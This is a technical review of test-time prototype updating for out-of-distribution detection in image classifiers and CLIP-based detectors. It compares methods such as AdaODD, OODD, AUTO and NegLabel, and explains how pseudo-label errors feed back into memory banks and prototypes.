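# Updating class prototypes at test time for out-of-distribution detection, and how pseudo-label errors reinforce themselves

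## Out-of-distribution detection with stored prototypes, and why shift breaks it

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes a model has learned. Inputs that do belong to one of those classes are in-distribution (ID). A classifier for ten kinds of animal will assign one of its ten labels to any image, including a photograph of a lorry, and *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) notes that deep networks tend to do this with high confidence. An OOD detector flags such inputs so that a person can examine them or the system can switch to a more cautious policy.

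Many out-of-distribution detectors measure how far each new input lies from a stored summary of the training data. One such summary is the class prototype, a vector that represents a class. Prototypes also reflect the conditions under which the training data were collected, so they become outdated when the weather, lighting or camera changes. Some detectors therefore update their prototypes during use. Because the new inputs have no labels, the detector has to rely on its own classifications, and a wrong one can distort the prototype used to classify later inputs.

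### From an image to a score

Just before its final classification layer, a neural network represents an image as a feature vector, a list of several hundred to a few thousand numbers. Training makes the vectors of images in the same class similar. Each vector can be treated as a point, and the distance between two points measures how much the images differ in the features the network has learned.

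Computing a prototype takes one pass over the labelled training data. The developer runs every training image of a class through the network and averages the resulting feature vectors, position by position. Writing f(x) for the feature vector of input x, the prototype of a class c with n training images is

p(c) = [f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ)] / n.

For a new input, the detector measures the distance from its feature vector to every prototype and keeps the smallest:

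S(x) = the minimum, over all classes c, of ‖f(x) − p(c)‖.

This is the OOD score. A high score means that the input resembles none of the known classes. The detector classifies an input as OOD if its score S(x) is at least a threshold λ, and as ID otherwise. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of nearly 40 methods, gives this rule for any scoring function. A developer can choose λ using ID data held back from training, for instance so that 95% of it is classified as ID.

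Suppose a driving camera's network knows two classes, cars and bicycles, and its feature vectors have only two numbers. Three training cars yield (8, 2), (9, 1) and (10, 3), so the car prototype is (9, 2). Three bicycles yield (1, 8), (2, 10) and (3, 9), so the bicycle prototype is (2, 9). The threshold is 2.5. A new car at (8, 3) lies 1.4 from the car prototype and 8.5 from the bicycle prototype, so its score is 1.4 and it passes. A deer at (6, 8) lies 6.7 from the car prototype and 4.1 from the bicycle prototype, so its score is 4.1 and the detector flags it.

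### A new class and a changed appearance

The deer belongs to a class that the network never learned, but a car in fog has changed only in appearance. This kind of change, where the inputs look different but their classes stay the same, is usually called covariate shift. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a blurry photograph of a dog, which a good system should still recognise as a dog.

Researchers have classified covariate-shifted images in different ways. According to *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), the 2020 paper that first brought covariate shift into OOD detection counted every shifted image as OOD. Later work counted them all as ID, on the grounds that a model should generalise to a foggy car rather than reject it. A third convention counts a shifted image as ID only if the classifier still gets it right, since rejecting an image that would otherwise be misclassified does no harm. Updating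 prototypes at test time requires the second convention, because it makes sense only if the detector is supposed to treat a known object in bad weather as ID and adapt to it.

However, a distance is a single number, so it can't separate the effect of a new class from the effect of bad weather. Suppose fog subtracts 3 from the first number of every feature vector in the example and adds 1 to the second.

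| Input | Feature vector | Distance to car prototype | Distance to bicycle prototype | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, clear | (8, 3) | 1.4 | 8.5 | 1.4 | ID |
| Deer, clear | (6, 8) | 6.7 | 4.1 | 4.1 | OOD |
| Car, fog | (5, 4) | 4.5 | 5.8 | 4.5 | OOD, a false alarm |
| Deer, fog | (3, 9) | 9.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | ID, a miss |

The foggy car scores higher than the deer did in clear weather, so no threshold can accept the foggy car and reject the clear-weather deer. The fog also happens to move the deer's feature vector almost onto the bicycle prototype, so the detector accepts it. Both mistakes occur because the prototypes describe clear weather. If they had shifted by the same amount as the feature vectors, to (6, 3) and (−1, 10), the car would again score 1.4 and the deer 4.1. Real fog does not shift every feature vector equally, and moving a prototype helps only to the extent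 that the feature vectors of its class shift together.

*ImageNet-OOD* reports the same confusion on real data. Every OOD detector in its comparison responded to the artificially corrupted photographs of ImageNet-C, although the objects in them belong to known classes.

### AUROC, FPR95 and the false-alarm rate

Papers on the subject report a few standard measures, and one of them goes by an ambiguous name.

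AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher OOD score than a random ID input. Suppose three ID images of cars score 1, 2 and 4, and two OOD images of deer score 3 and 5. The deer has the higher score in five of the six deer-car pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. A detector whose scores carry no information has an AUROC of 50%, and a value below 50% means that OOD inputs tend to score as more familiar than ID inputs.

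AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked. If fog added 3 to every score, AUROC would not change, but a threshold fixed at 2.5 would flag everything on the road. Measures that depend on a threshold therefore need to be reported alongside AUROC.

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as ID when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. For example, if the threshold accepts 950 of 1,000 ID inputs and 300 of 1,000 OOD inputs, FPR95 is 30%. The false-alarm rate is the share of ID inputs that the detector flags as OOD. It is 5% by construction on the data used to set the threshold. If fog arrives and the detector flags 200 of the next 1,000 ID inputs with the same threshold, the false-alarm rate has risen to 20%.

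Readers comparing false positive rates (FPR) from two papers should check how each defines the term, because papers differ on which group counts as positive. In the definition just given, ID inputs are the positives, and a false positive is an OOD input accepted as ID. Hendrycks and colleagues, like Zhang and colleagues, treat OOD inputs as the positives. The FPR95 of Hendrycks and colleagues is the share of ID inputs flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD inputs. If catching 950 of the 1,000 OOD inputs above meant flagging 400 ID inputs, the same detector would have an FPR95 of 40% on their definition and 30% on the earlier one. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, uses plain "FPR" for the false-alarm rate, which is the share of ID inputs flagged at a working threshold.

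### Stored statistics under heavy corruption

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, measured how much a change in image appearance harms out-of-distribution detection. They took a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and tested it on equal mixes of ImageNet test images and images from one of five out-of-distribution datasets. They applied 15 kinds of corruption to both halves, including noise, blur and weather effects, at severity level 5, the strongest in the standard suite.

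Ten of the compared detectors rely on training-set statistics, such as class means, covariances or stored features. On clean images, their AUROCs range from 70% to 91% and average 83%. Under corruption, the average drops to 48%, about chance level, and individual AUROCs range from 26% to 71%.

Among them, the detector most similar to the worked example uses the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance to a class mean after rescaling for the normal spread of the features. Its single-layer version falls from 81% to 26%. Against corrupted wildlife photographs from iNaturalist it scores 14%, which means that in about six pairs out of seven it rates the foreign image as more familiar. A nearest-neighbour detector, which stores individual training features instead of their means, does little better, falling from 76% to 38%, so averaging is evidently not the root cause.

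Eight other detectors in the comparison store nothing from the training set and score each image from the network's response to it or from the current batch. They stay between 73% and 80% on the same corrupted images. Lee and colleagues conclude that statistics which help on clean data can become misaligned with the inputs under covariate shift, and the ImageNet figures support this. The evidence is weaker on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, where detectors with and without a stored reference both average about 63% under corruption. All of these figures come from the harshest corruption level, so they are weak evidence about milder corruption, such as light mist.

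The features of corrupted images still contained the information needed to tell ID from OOD. Lee and colleagues used the true labels to average the ID images' features into one point and the OOD images' features into another, then scored each image by its position between the two. This separated the groups very well, with or without corruption. DART, the detector they built on this finding, must instead estimate both points from the unlabelled stream.

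### Updating from unlabelled inputs

Test-time adaptation means using the unlabelled inputs a deployed model receives to update the model or its stored statistics. In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trace the approach to work by Sun and colleagues, who showed that a model can improve during use by updating its state in this way. The survey counts stored memory as well as network weights as state, so its definition covers a detector that updates only its prototypes and leaves the network unchanged.

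To move the right prototype, the system must decide which class an unlabelled input belongs to. It assigns the input a pseudo-label, which it then learns from as if it were true. Dong-Hyun Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, used this technique to train networks on a few labelled handwritten digits and many unlabelled ones. He labelled each unlabelled digit with the class that had the highest predicted probability, and recalculated the label every time the network was updated. With 600 labelled digits, the test error fell from 8.57% to 5.03%. Lee gave the pseudo-labels no influence at the start of training and increased their influence slowly, so that they would be as close as possible to the true labels.

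When a network trains on its own incorrect predictions, it grows more confident in them and tends to resist later correction. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) call this confirmation bias in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, plain pseudo-labelling with 4,000 labelled images gave an error of 11.40%. Training on blends of two images and their labels, which lowers the network's confidence, reduced the error to 7.16%. Those experiments used a fixed training set with some true labels. A deployed system usually receives no true labels after it starts work, so it has less information to correct its errors.

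*Test-Time Classifier Adjustment Module for Model-Agnostic Domain Generalization* (Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2021) introduced prototypes to test-time adaptation with T3A, the "test-time templates adjuster". T3A leaves the feature extractor unchanged. For each class, it starts from the classifier's own weight vector, adds the features of test images that the original classifier assigns to that class, and uses the average as the new prototype. On four benchmarks with changed image styles or locations, it raised the average accuracy of a standard network by 1.5 points. T3A is not an OOD detector, because it assigns every input to a known class, but a detector that updated its prototypes this way would share a weakness that Iwasawa and Matsuo identified. Some of the assigned classes, or pseudo-labels, are wrong, and the features added under them make the prototypes noisier. T3A therefore discards the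 inputs on which the classifier is least certain. *BP-TTA* (2026), a later method of this kind, updates its prototypes gradually and only from high-confidence inputs, because pseudo-labels grow noisier as conditions keep changing.

Wang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Decoupled Prototype Learning for Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, found that label noise built up in a network that updated its weights using confident pseudo-labels. The network's cumulative accuracy kept falling as it adapted to cartoons and sketches, styles absent from its training data. They attribute the decline to a cycle in which a badly adapted model produces more wrong labels and then adapts to them.

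A frozen prototype avoids that cycle but becomes outdated, even without a change as large as heavy fog. With only the difference between training and test data, Balachandran measured a false-alarm rate of 19.4% at thresholds set for 10%. A moving prototype can follow the change if the right inputs move it, but the foggy road shows how hard this is to ensure. The detector flags the foggy car, so an update rule that learns only from accepted inputs never moves the car prototype into the fog. The detector accepts the foggy deer as a bicycle. If the rule then moves the bicycle prototype a tenth of the way towards the deer, from (2, 9) to (2.1, 9), the next deer at the same spot scores 0.9 instead of 1.0. The update also moves the prototype further from (−1, 10), the correct position for bicycles in this fog.

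## Memory banks and growing prototype sets in image classifiers

A class prototype describes only what a known class looks like. A detector can also store features of the inputs it has flagged, so that after flagging one deer it can recognise another by its similarity to the first. AdaODD and OODD, two detectors for image classifiers, store these features as individual vectors in a memory bank. Open-world test-time training instead adds new prototypes alongside those of the known classes.

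In each design, the system decides whether to admit an input to the store and under which label. The consequences of this decision depend on where the label comes from. In closed-loop labelling, the system computes pseudo-labels from the store, and those labels then change the store. Suppose the system mistakenly stores a dusty car as OOD. The next dusty car resembles the stored one, so the system is more likely to store it as OOD too. In frozen-reference labelling, the pseudo-labels come from a model or data set that the stream cannot change. The stored car may still raise the final scores of other dusty cars, but it does not affect which of them enter the store.

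### Storing every confident decision

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Model-free Test Time Adaptation for Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, built AdaODD on top of a nearest-neighbour detector. Its bank starts with the feature vector of every training image, rescaled to length 1. Each entry zᵢ carries a weight sᵢ, which is 1 for training images. For a new input with feature vector z, AdaODD finds the k closest entries and averages their weighted distances:

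D(x) = [s₁‖z − z₁‖ + s₂‖z − z₂‖ + … + sₖ‖z − zₖ‖] / k.

The input counts as OOD if D(x) is above a threshold λ that passes 95% of held-back ID images. AdaODD then decides whether to store the input, using a margin γ of at least 1:

- If D(x) is above γλ, the input enters the bank as OOD, with a larger weight κ.
- If D(x) is below λ/γ, it enters as ID, with weight 1.
- If D(x) lies between the two, AdaODD does not store it.

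The larger weight is necessary because a short distance normally means that an input is familiar. Zhang and colleagues give an example with λ = 1 and k = 1. An OOD input at (2, 2) lies 1.41 from the nearest training feature, at (1, 1), so the detector flags it. If the bank also holds an earlier OOD input at (2.5, 2.5) with weight 1, the nearest distance drops to 0.71 and the detector accepts the new input. With a weight of 5, the score becomes 3.5 and the detector flags it again. An input within 0.2 of the stored one would still score below 1 and pass, so the weight doesn't solve the problem completely. AdaODD averages over many neighbours (50 on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet), which makes such a miss less likely.

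AdaODD never removes entries, so the bank grows throughout the stream and a wrong entry stays permanently. Its labelling is closed-loop because the neighbours that determine D(x) include earlier admissions. If AdaODD stores an ID image as OOD, it multiplies that image's distance to similar ID images by κ, which can push them over the admission threshold too. Re-implemented banks in the style of AdaODD and OODD have collapsed, as described in the section on how labelling errors compound.

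AdaODD's published results were strong for 2023. On CIFAR-10, its FPR95 averaged 7.2% over five OOD datasets, compared with 30.8% for the plain nearest-neighbour detector, the best earlier method tested on the same network. On ImageNet, AdaODD cut FPR95 from 54.0% to 16.0%. The gain was smaller on four OOD datasets chosen to be difficult, where FPR95 fell from 29.1% to 20.5%.

In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues set the threshold on ID images and then tested the detector on OOD images alone. A detector that flagged every image as OOD would have scored well on this test, so they ran two checks. First, they passed the ID images through the adapted ImageNet detector again, and it accepted 93.1% of them, down from 95% before adaptation. Second, they shuffled CIFAR-10 images together with images from each of four OOD datasets, and FPR95 stayed within one percentage point of the earlier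 results.

AdaODD's best ImageNet FPR95, 16.0%, used a margin of γ = 1.0. At that value there is no middle band, so every input enters the bank under one label or the other. Admitting every input happened to do little damage on these test streams. Raising γ to 1.1 kept 94.4% of ID images but increased FPR95 to 30.2%, and raising it to 1.2 increased FPR95 to 37.8%. Newer selection rules try to avoid this trade-off.

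Zhang and colleagues also tried a score that compares an input's distance to stored ID features with its distance to stored OOD features. When they supplied true OOD images, using 10% of the test set, the average AUROC was 99.8%. When the detector had to collect its own OOD examples from low-confidence inputs, AUROC fell to 1.8%. They attribute the drop to the OOD set starting empty and later taking in mislabelled inputs. But random labelling errors should pull AUROC towards 50%, so a value near zero suggests a systematic error.

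Zhang and colleagues also tested covariate shift by mixing noisy CIFAR-10 images with the OOD datasets. FPR95 changed by no more than 0.2 points, even at the highest noise level, and they concluded that covariate shift matters relatively little. However, they did not report how many of the noisy ID images AdaODD flagged as OOD. If the threshold stayed at its clean setting, as in their other mixed streams, FPR95 counts only missed OOD images and would not show a surge in false alarms.

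### Keeping only the most foreign-looking features

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *OODD*, limit the size of the bank and do not let its contents determine the labels. Before deployment, they build a fixed dictionary of ID features. They take four random crops of each training image and keep the one that the classifier labels with the highest confidence. From these, they keep the half in each class with the highest confidence.

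During use, OODD compares each input with this dictionary by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two feature vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The input's familiarity, S_in, is the K-th highest of its similarities to the dictionary entries, where K is between 5 and 100 depending on the dataset. A second store, the priority queue, holds the inputs with the lowest S_in so far. If the queue has room for three inputs and holds ones with S_in values of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, a new input at 0.4 replaces the one at 0.5, but a new input at 0.6 is not added.

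The final score combines both stores. With a high score meaning OOD, it is

S(x) = (5th-highest similarity to the stored OOD features) − S_in(x).

The stored OOD features include the queue and a small fixed set of low-confidence crops from the training images. Similar crops also fill the queue at the start, so that early scores don't depend on a handful of inputs.

OODD uses frozen-reference labelling, because S_in depends only on the ID dictionary and a network that never changes. Its weakness is that it admits inputs by rank, with no fixed threshold, so the queue collects the inputs that look least like ID data even if none of them is OOD. Yang and colleagues found that a very large queue accumulates ID images and detects OOD inputs less well. In their theoretical argument, the queue increases the estimated probability that an accepted input is ID only if the share of true OOD entries exceeds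 η₁/(η₁ + η₂), where η₁ and η₂ set how strongly wrong and right entries, respectively, affect the estimate. If the constants are equal, more than half of the entries must be OOD.

A stream with few OOD inputs can easily break that condition. Yang and colleagues ran one test with 10,000 ID images and 100 OOD images. AUROC fluctuated over the first few batches, then settled at similar values regardless of the queue's initial contents. The queue in their main ImageNet experiments had 2,048 slots. A queue of that size could hold at most 100 true OOD images from such a stream, so at least 95% of its slots would hold something else.

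The removal rule also favours early entries. An entry stays, however old, until one that looks more out-of-distribution replaces it. Yang and colleagues streamed three OOD datasets in different orders, with CIFAR-100 as the ID data. FPR95 for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, was 8.1% when SVHN came first, 17.8% when it came second and 18.7% when it came third. The other two datasets followed the same pattern. OODD still improved detection in every position; without it, FPR95 on SVHN was 51.8%. The order effect is consistent with the first dataset's features keeping their places and leaving less room for later ones.

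On the OpenOOD benchmark, OODD did best when the OOD images differed greatly from the training data. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, its FPR95 on such images was 24.7%, compared with 50.7% for the best earlier method in the comparison. It did worse on OOD images that resembled the training classes. On ImageNet-1K, its AUROC for these images was 72.7%, compared with 77.5% for TULIP, another test-time method, and 76.5% for using the classifier's largest raw output. A low rank in S_in does not reliably identify these images as OOD, because unusual ID images rank just as low.

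In tests on a 200-class version of ImageNet, the queue provided most of the benefit. Adding it alone lowered FPR95 on very different OOD images from 30.4% to 21.5%, and the complete method reached 20.9%. When Yang and colleagues initialized the queue with a few real examples of the OOD data, FPR95 dropped to 16.8%, which gives some idea of how much the method would gain from better labels.

### Adding prototypes above a fitted threshold

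AdaODD and OODD leave the network unchanged. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Open-World Test-Time Training*, studied classifiers that keep training on the test stream to cope with covariate shift, and measured how OOD images in the stream affect them. They call these images "strong OOD" and call covariate-shifted images of known classes, which count as ID here, "weak OOD".

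Their own method starts with one prototype p(c) for each known class and gives every input the score

o(x) = 1 − the maximum, over all classes c, of cos(f(x), p(c)).

Li and colleagues observed that these scores tend to form two peaks, a low one for ID images and a high one for OOD images. They place the threshold between the peaks by choosing the τ that minimises

Var{o(x) : o(x) > τ} + Var{o(x) : o(x) ≤ τ}.

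The pruning objective adds the variance of the scores above the threshold to the variance of those below, so the sum is small when each group is compact. The method tries every threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, using a moving record of 512 scores. For the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8, a threshold of 0.5 gives a sum of 0.0075 and a threshold of 0.25 gives 0.049, so 0.5 is the better threshold. At 0.5, the method rejects the inputs that scored 0.7 and 0.8 and excludes them from training on the known classes.

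The expansion rule decides which inputs become new OOD prototypes. It uses an extended score that measures similarity to the known-class prototypes, P_s, and to the OOD prototypes added so far, P_n:

õ(x) = 1 − the maximum, over all p in P_s ∪ P_n, of cos(f(x), p).

The method fits a second threshold τ̃ to these scores with the same objective. If õ(x) > τ̃, it adds f(x) to P_n. It adds prototypes one at a time so that, once one is added, near-copies of it no longer qualify. P_n is a queue that holds up to 100 prototypes, and when it is full, each new prototype replaces the oldest. The network is changing, so an older prototype may no longer match the feature vector the network would now produce for the same image.

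The OOD prototypes affect the score that decides whether to reject an image only indirectly, through training. One part of the training loss pulls accepted images towards their class prototypes, and another pushes flagged images away from all the known classes. A third keeps the mean and covariance of the accepted features close to those of the training data. Each round of pseudo-labels changes the network that computes the next round. To limit the damage from wrong labels, the method trains its prototypes only on the half of each batch whose scores lie furthest from the threshold.

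Li and colleagues then tested earlier adaptation methods on CIFAR10-C, a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, mixed with an equal number of SVHN images. They gave every method the same OOD detector. The table lists the share of ID images classified correctly, counting rejected ID images as errors, and the share of OOD images rejected. The harmonic mean of the two is high only if both shares are high. The last column gives the harmonic mean when random noise images replace the SVHN images.

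| Method | ID correct | OOD rejected | Harmonic mean, SVHN | Harmonic mean, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 60.9% | 86.4% | 71.5% | 81.4% |
| BN: recomputes normalisation statistics | 79.2% | 94.7% | 86.3% | 85.1% |
| TTT++: aligns feature statistics with the training data | 68.8% | 85.8% | 76.3% | 47.9% |
| TENT: trains for more certain predictions | 66.7% | 82.5% | 73.8% | 32.8% |
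| SHOT: trains on pseudo-labels and for certainty | 70.0% | 72.6% | 71.3% | 67.2% |
| TTAC: aligns feature statistics overall and by class | 77.3% | 81.1% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Li and colleagues | 85.0% | 87.9% | 86.4% | 91.6% |

BN, the simplest form of adaptation, does no gradient training. The four earlier methods that do train scored 7 to 15 points below it on the SVHN mixture. With random noise, all four scored worse than a network that hadn't adapted, and TENT fell to 32.8%. According to Li and colleagues, this happens because methods that learn from their own predictions have to assign OOD images to known classes, and methods that align feature statistics include OOD images in their estimates.

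With noise as the OOD data, their own method clearly outperformed BN. With SVHN it was only 0.2 points ahead, classifying more ID images correctly but also accepting more OOD images. On the SVHN mixture, training with known-class prototypes alone gave a harmonic mean of 72.7%. Adding OOD prototypes raised it to 77.4%, and then adding the statistical alignment term raised it to 86.4%.

The pruning objective always returns a threshold, so if the stream contained no OOD images and the scores had a single peak, it would still split the ID images into two groups and reject one. When Li and colleagues lowered the ratio of OOD to ID images from 1.0 to 0.2, the harmonic mean fell from 79.0% to 69.2% with CIFAR100-C, the OOD dataset that most resembles the ID data. They described the method as insensitive to the ratio, which holds for the other four OOD datasets. They did not test ratios below 0.2,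 although many deployed systems presumably receive OOD inputs less often than that.

### Changing the network instead of a store

*AUTO* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2023), by a different team from OODD's, uses OOD inputs to update the network's weights instead of storing their features. It labels an input pseudo-ID if the network's confidence (its highest class probability) is above an upper threshold, and pseudo-OOD if it is below a lower one. For each pseudo-OOD input, AUTO trains the last block of the feature extractor for two steps, pushing the network towards giving every class the same probability.

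Training on OOD inputs alone cut accuracy on CIFAR-100 ID images from 77.5% to 65.9%. AUTO therefore also trains on a memory of one ID image per class, which brought accuracy back to 77.6% and lowered FPR95 from 60.3% to 12.5%. A pseudo-ID input replaces the stored image of the same class. This updating did not help, since a fixed memory of class prototypes performed about equally well when half the stream was OOD and slightly better when a tenth of it was. Another loss term uses a frozen copy of the original network to discourage the updated network from changing its predicted class. The updated network, not the frozen copy, decides which inputs are pseudo-OOD, so the labelling is closed-loop.

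AUTO's average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 11.9% over six OOD datasets, compared with 71.3% for a nearest-neighbour detector. On ImageNet the average was 13.5%, but AUTO lowered ID accuracy from 76.1% to 73.4%. The benefit depended heavily on how much of the stream was OOD. With Places365, a collection of scene photographs, as the OOD data, FPR95 was 81.5% without adaptation. With AUTO, it was 77.8% when a tenth of the stream was OOD and 47.5% when half was.

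AUTO failed under covariate shift. On clean CIFAR-100 images mixed with Places365, its AUROC was 87.6%. When Yang and colleagues replaced the ID images with corrupted ones, AUROC fell to 3.2% and FPR95 rose to 100%. The unadapted network's AUROC on the same images was 54.3%. The likely cause is that corruption lowers the network's confidence, so AUTO labels the corrupted ID images as OOD and trains the network to be even less confident about them. A separate test supports this, since AUTO learned to distinguish corrupted from clean CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 98.7%. A detector used in fog would face both covariate shift and OOD inputs, and Yang and colleagues concluded that such streams call for new methods.

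### Which labels can feed back

The four methods' published scores come from different networks and OOD datasets, so they can't be used to rank the methods, but the algorithms can be compared directly.

| Method | What it stores or changes | What assigns the label | How this affects the score | How old entries leave | Labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaODD | Features of inputs judged OOD or ID | Distance to the current bank | Weighted distance to the nearest entries | They never leave | Closed-loop |
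| OODD | A bounded queue of the most foreign-looking features | Similarity to a fixed ID dictionary | Similarity to the queue raises the OOD score | The most familiar-looking entry leaves first | Frozen-reference |
| Open-world test-time training | Up to 100 OOD prototypes, and network weights | Similarity to prototypes, computed by the current network | Indirectly, by training the network | The oldest prototype leaves first | Closed-loop |
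| AUTO | Network weights, and one ID image per class | Confidence of the current network | Training lowers confidence on pseudo-OOD inputs | A newer ID image replaces the old one; weight changes have no removal step | Closed-loop |

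## Visual prototypes learned from the stream in vision-language models

AdaODD and OODD need training images to fill their first memory bank. A vision-language model can start without them because it turns images and text into vectors in one shared space, so the name of a class can supply its first prototype. The most widely used model of this kind is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. OpenAI trained it on hundreds of millions of captioned images so that an image's vector lies closer to the vector of its own caption than to those of other captions.

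A text vector only roughly describes how a class looks, so several recent detectors start from text and learn visual prototypes from the unlabelled stream. Some also use the learned prototypes to select which images to add next, while others use a frozen score.

### Class names and unrelated words as prototypes

To set up a CLIP detector, a developer puts each class name into a short phrase, such as "The nice car.", and passes it through CLIP's text encoder. The resulting vector, rescaled to length 1, is the class prototype. Image vectors also have length 1, so the dot product of an image vector z and a text prototype r(y) is their cosine similarity. A softmax turns the similarities into probabilities:

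P(y | x) = exp(z·r(y)/τ) / [sum over all known classes k of exp(z·r(k)/τ)].

The temperature τ is usually 0.01, so a class that leads another by 0.01 in similarity gets 2.7 times the other's probability. Maximum concept matching (MCM), a detector from 2022, uses the largest of these probabilities as its score. A high score indicates an ID input, the reverse of the distance scores in earlier sections.

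MCM divides all the probability among the known classes, even for a deer when the only known classes are cars and bicycles. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, gave the deer somewhere else to go. Their method, NegLabel, collects thousands of words whose meanings are far from every known class and uses their text vectors as OOD prototypes. Its score is the share of the probability that the known classes keep:

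S(x) = [sum over known classes of exp(z·r(y)/τ)] / [sum over known classes and negative words of exp(z·r(y)/τ)].

Suppose a photograph of a deer has a similarity of 0.20 to "car" and 0.19 to "bicycle". MCM gives it a score of 0.73 and would probably accept it as a car. If the negative words are "antler", with a similarity of 0.23, and "teapot", with 0.15, the NegLabel score is only 0.06.

### The gap between text and image features

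Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection*, argue that a class prototype should be made of image features. They first work out where the best prototypes would lie if every image had its true label. The best prototype for class y points in the direction of

[sum over images of y of (1 − πᵢ)zᵢ] − [sum over all other images of πᵢzᵢ],

where πᵢ is the probability of class y that the best prototypes themselves assign to image i. Images of the class pull the prototype towards them, and other images push it away, most strongly when they resemble the class. Because the formula adds and subtracts only image vectors, the prototype lies in their span, the set of all vectors that such sums can produce.

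A text vector may lie partly outside that span. If the part inside has length s, the squared distance between the text vector and the best visual prototype is at least 2(1 − s), which is 0.4 when s = 0.8. Hu and colleagues call this mismatch the modality gap and conclude that better wording cannot remove it.

The bound is too weak to support that conclusion. The version of CLIP in Hu and colleagues' main tests represents an image by 512 numbers, so 512 linearly independent image vectors span the whole space. Every text vector then lies inside the span, s equals 1 and the bound is zero. The ImageNet validation set has 50,000 images, so their vectors almost certainly span the space. Earlier studies that Hu and colleagues cite give better, empirical evidence for a gap, since they found CLIP's image and text vectors in clearly separate regions of the space.

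### Learning from soft pseudo-labels

Without true labels, Hu and colleagues use CLIP's own predictions. Each image gets a soft pseudo-label, which is the full set of probabilities P(y | x) from the frozen text prototypes, and not only the most likely class. The visual prototypes w(y) start as copies of the text prototypes and produce their own probabilities, Q(y | x), with a temperature κ of 0.05. The loss is the cross-entropy between P and Q. Its gradient gives a simple update:

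w(y) ← w(y) + (η/κ) [P(y | x) − Q(y | x)] z, rescaled to length 1.

A class's prototype moves towards the image if the frozen model gives that class more probability than the visual prototypes do, and away from it if the frozen model gives less. The two temperatures have to differ, because if κ were also 0.01, P and Q would be identical at the start and no prototype would ever move.

The step size is η = 0.1/√c, where c is the number of images admitted so far, so η/κ is 2/√c. If the frozen model gives an image a 0.9 probability of "car" and the visual prototypes give it 0.6, the update adds 0.6 times the image's vector to the car prototype if the image is the first admitted, 0.06 times if it is the hundredth, and 0.006 times if it is the ten-thousandth. Because c counts images from all the known classes together, the prototype of a class that first appears late in the stream changes slowly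 from the start. All the prototypes would also adapt slowly if the weather changed after a million images.

Before any update, the frozen NegLabel score sorts the images:

- If S(x) is at least 0.95, the image updates the prototypes of the known classes.
- If S(x) is at most 0.05, it updates the OOD prototypes, which start as the vectors of 10,000 negative words.
- If S(x) lies in between, it updates nothing.

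The example deer, at 0.06, would fall just inside the uncertain band. OOD prototypes have their own count and soft pseudo-labels, which are spread over the negative words.

### Admission by a frozen score

NegLabel's score depends only on the image and on fixed text vectors, so labelling images with it is frozen-reference labelling. The order in which images arrive does not affect which ones are admitted or what labels they get, and admitting one image cannot cause another to be admitted.

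Mistakes still persist. A dusty car admitted as OOD pulls some OOD prototypes towards dusty cars, which lowers the final scores of later dusty cars. If the frozen score puts every dusty car below 0.05, seeing more of them will not average out the error, because they all pull the prototypes in the same direction. The visual prototypes gradually learn to reproduce the frozen model's errors along with its correct answers. Early mistakes also have the largest effect per image, because the update steps are largest then.

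A small feedback loop remains within each image. The algorithm updates the prototypes before computing the final score, so an OOD image mistaken for ID has already moved the known-class prototypes towards itself when the detector scores it.

### What the regret bound covers

Hu and colleagues also offer a convergence guarantee, in the form of a bound on regret. Regret is the total loss of the moving prototypes minus the total loss of the best fixed prototypes in hindsight. For M prototypes and N images, they state that it is at most

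(2M/ρ + ε²ρ) √N,

where ρ is the 0.1 in the step size and ε is a limit on the size of the gradient. Dividing by N shows that the average regret per image shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

The loss in this bound measures how well the prototypes fit the pseudo-labels, not the true labels. If CLIP labels every foggy deer a bicycle and NegLabel accepts them all as ID, prototypes that place foggy deer near bicycles have a low loss. Regret can therefore be low even when the detector fails to flag any of these deer as OOD.

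The constants are also large. With 1,000 known classes, the first term alone is 20,000√N. For 50,000 admitted images, this allows an average regret of 89 per image, although the loss on one image cannot exceed about 47 at this temperature. The bound is uninformative until about 180,000 images have been admitted, and for the 10,000 OOD prototypes, until more than 16 million have been.

The proof also has a gap. It treats rescaling to length 1 as a projection and relies on projections being non-expansive, meaning that they never increase the distance between two points. That is guaranteed for projections onto a convex set, such as a solid ball, but rescaling to length 1 projects onto a sphere, which is only the ball's surface and is not convex.

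The step can fail, as a small example shows. An image at (0.6, 0.8) pushes a prototype at (1, 0) away with a weight of 0.5, moving it to (0.7, −0.4). The prototype is now 1.57 from a comparison prototype at (0, 1). Rescaling it to length 1 moves it to (0.87, −0.50) and increases the distance to 1.73, but the proof requires that rescaling never increase the distance. This failure is possible whenever a push leaves a prototype shorter than 1, which happens if the prototype points partly in the image's direction and the push is moderate. Pulls towards an image with positive similarity make the prototype longer, so they don't cause this failure.

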